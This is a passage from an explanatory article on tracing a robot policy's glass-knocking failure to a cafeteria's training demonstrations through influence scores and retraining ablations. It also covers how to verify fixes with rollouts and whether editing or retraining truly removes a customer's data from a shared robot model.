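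She scores the post-training data with an influence method like CUPID, using a return of 1 when a glass falls and 0 when it doesn't. The cafeteria supplied 52 of the 90 highest-scoring demonstrations, compared with about 7 expected by chance. When she repeats the calculation with 100 fresh rollouts, the ranking of individual demonstrations changes a lot, but 49 of the top 90 still come from the cafeteria. The scores are therefore better evidence about the cafeteria's demonstrations as a group than about any one of them. She can't score the pretraining data because another company holds it.

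Finally, she removes all 90 cafeteria demonstrations, including those with low scores, along with any synthetic copies and captions made from them. The company repeats the post-training five times without them, five times with all the data and five times without 90 randomly chosen demonstrations. It then runs each policy for 200 rollouts with the plate and the glass.

| Post-training data | Glass knocked over, five training runs | Average |
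|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 demonstrations | 25%, 21%, 28%, 18%, 23% | 23.0% |
| Without 90 random demonstrations | 22%, 26%, 19%, 24%, 21% | 22.4% |
| Without the 90 from the cafeteria | 8%, 11%, 6%, 10%, 7% | 8.4% |

Removing the cafeteria's demonstrations lowers the average by 14.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 19 that allows for differences between training runs. The deployed policy's rate of 24 percent is within the range of the five policies trained on all the data, so there is no sign that it came from an unusual training run. If each run takes 64 GPU-hours, the fifteen runs take 960 GPU-hours, and the 3,000 rollouts take 100 hours of robot time at two minutes each.

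This evidence permits the following finding:

> The robot knocked over a glass in 6 of 200 trials, each time while putting a plate beside a stemmed glass. When we repeated post-training without the cafeteria's 90 demonstrations, the failure rate in that arrangement fell from about 23 to 8 percent, averaged over five training runs. Removing 90 randomly chosen demonstrations instead made no measurable difference. As a group, the cafeteria's demonstrations contributed substantially to this failure. We have not identified the cause of the remaining failures, and we could not examine the pretraining data.

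It does not permit this one:

> The robot learned to knock over glasses from demonstration 417. The operator who recorded it caused the accident, and the robot will be safe once the company deletes the recording.

Nobody retrained the policy without demonstration 417 alone, and removing it might change nothing with 89 similar demonstrations still in the data. The robot still knocked over glasses after all 90 were removed. The experiment also doesn't show who was at fault. The operator did the job correctly with plastic tumblers, and the company decided to use the recordings for a robot that would handle stemmed glasses.

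That distinction could affect who pays. Mondaq's *Who Is Liable When Robots Fail?*, an article on Swiss law, says that the source of a defect becomes decisive if a robot keeps learning or someone reprograms it after the sale. One question is whether the business operating it used unsuitable training data. The article recommends that contracts provide for controlled changes and tamper-proof logs, which an investigator would need for the first steps above.

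### Proving that a fix worked

Even when the policy is trained without the cafeteria's demonstrations, about 8 percent of trials with the plate and glass end badly. The company could add demonstrations with stemmed glasses or edit the trained policy. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes changing a policy's weights to remove a recurring failure while trying to preserve successful behaviour. Either way, the company has to show the result in new rollouts.

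The cup experiment compared several such fixes on a real arm, using π0.5 and the smaller ACT policy. The table shows successes in 20 trials.

| Version | π0.5 | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 2 | 5 |
| Retrained without the 30 bad ones | 19 | 20 |
| Edited towards the correct movement where the bad ones diverge | 17 | 18 |
| Trained further on the 100 good ones | 18 | 9 |
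| Edited to reproduce the 30 bad ones less well | 8 | 7 |

Further training on good demonstrations repaired π0.5 but not ACT, so a company can't assume that a fix for one policy will work on another. The type of failure matters as well as the number. In 17 of the original π0.5's 18 failures, the arm swayed and knocked over the target. After the edit towards the correct movement, the policy failed in three of 20 trials, but never in this way. That is good evidence of an improvement, though the true rate of such failures could still plausibly be as high as about 14 percent.

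People judged these trials from shuffled video without knowing which version they were watching. However, the researchers finished all the trials of one version before starting the next, so a gradual change in the equipment could have affected the comparison. A company testing its fix for the glasses should alternate trials of the old and new versions.

The company also has to decide whether to show that the fix made the robot knock over glasses less often, or only that the new rate is below a set limit. Showing that the rate fell from 3 to 1 percent takes about 765 ordinary rollouts of each version. Showing that the new rate is at most 1 percent takes only 300 rollouts of the new version, if no glass falls. But a policy that knocks over a glass in 0.5 percent of trials has only a 22 percent chance of passing this second test. The fix produces a new version, so the company also has to repeat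 the safety tests for the robot's other tasks.

### Removing a customer's episodes from a shared model

The cafeteria's owner might ask the company to remove his recordings from a policy that many customers use. Stapp (2026), in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, notes that shared robot models blend data from different sites, and that there is no straightforward way to measure or remove one site's contribution. He advises customers to settle in the contract who may train on their data and who controls any model made for their site.

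With good records, the company can delete the recordings and everything made from them, list the policies that trained on them, and retrain without them. Editing the existing policy would take less computation, but the cup experiment shows why a change in behaviour isn't proof of removal. The researchers tested whether a policy still reproduced the removed demonstrations better than similar ones it had never trained on. A score of 1 means it did so in every comparison, and 0.5 is chance. The ACT policy edited towards the correct movement scored 1.000, the same as before the edit, while policies retrained without the demonstrations averaged 0.639. The researchers call the edited policy "repaired, but not forgotten". The edit had changed the policy mainly where the bad demonstrations diverge from the good ones, and left its memory of how the bad ones end almost intact. The diverging part makes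 up about 9 percent of the bad demonstrations' recorded moments.

In one training run, pushing the policy away from the removed demonstrations brought its score close to that of a retrained policy, but moved the robot's actions further from those of a retrained policy. The same edit gave different results in two other runs. Every edited ACT policy failed the earlier test against 19 retrained policies because it was more unusual than all 19.

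In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) suppress unwanted behaviour in OpenVLA by editing selected parts of the model that process images, connect them to language and produce actions. On data from Open X-Embodiment, their method and a simpler edit both scored 93 on forgetting, but their method kept task success at 78 percent, compared with 40 percent for the simpler edit. They say their method does not provide certified erasure.

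Removal is much easier if the company plans for it. In the cup experiment, π0.5's original weights stayed frozen and the demonstrations affected only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. To remove the 30 demonstrations, the researchers could train a new adapter on the other 100 without repeating the pretraining. A robotics company could keep each customer's recordings out of the shared weights and use them only to train that customer's adapter, which it could delete on request. If the cafeteria's recordings have already entered the shared weights, the company can promise to leave them out of the next version it trains from a checkpoint made before they were added. It shouldn't claim that editing the current version has removed their influence.
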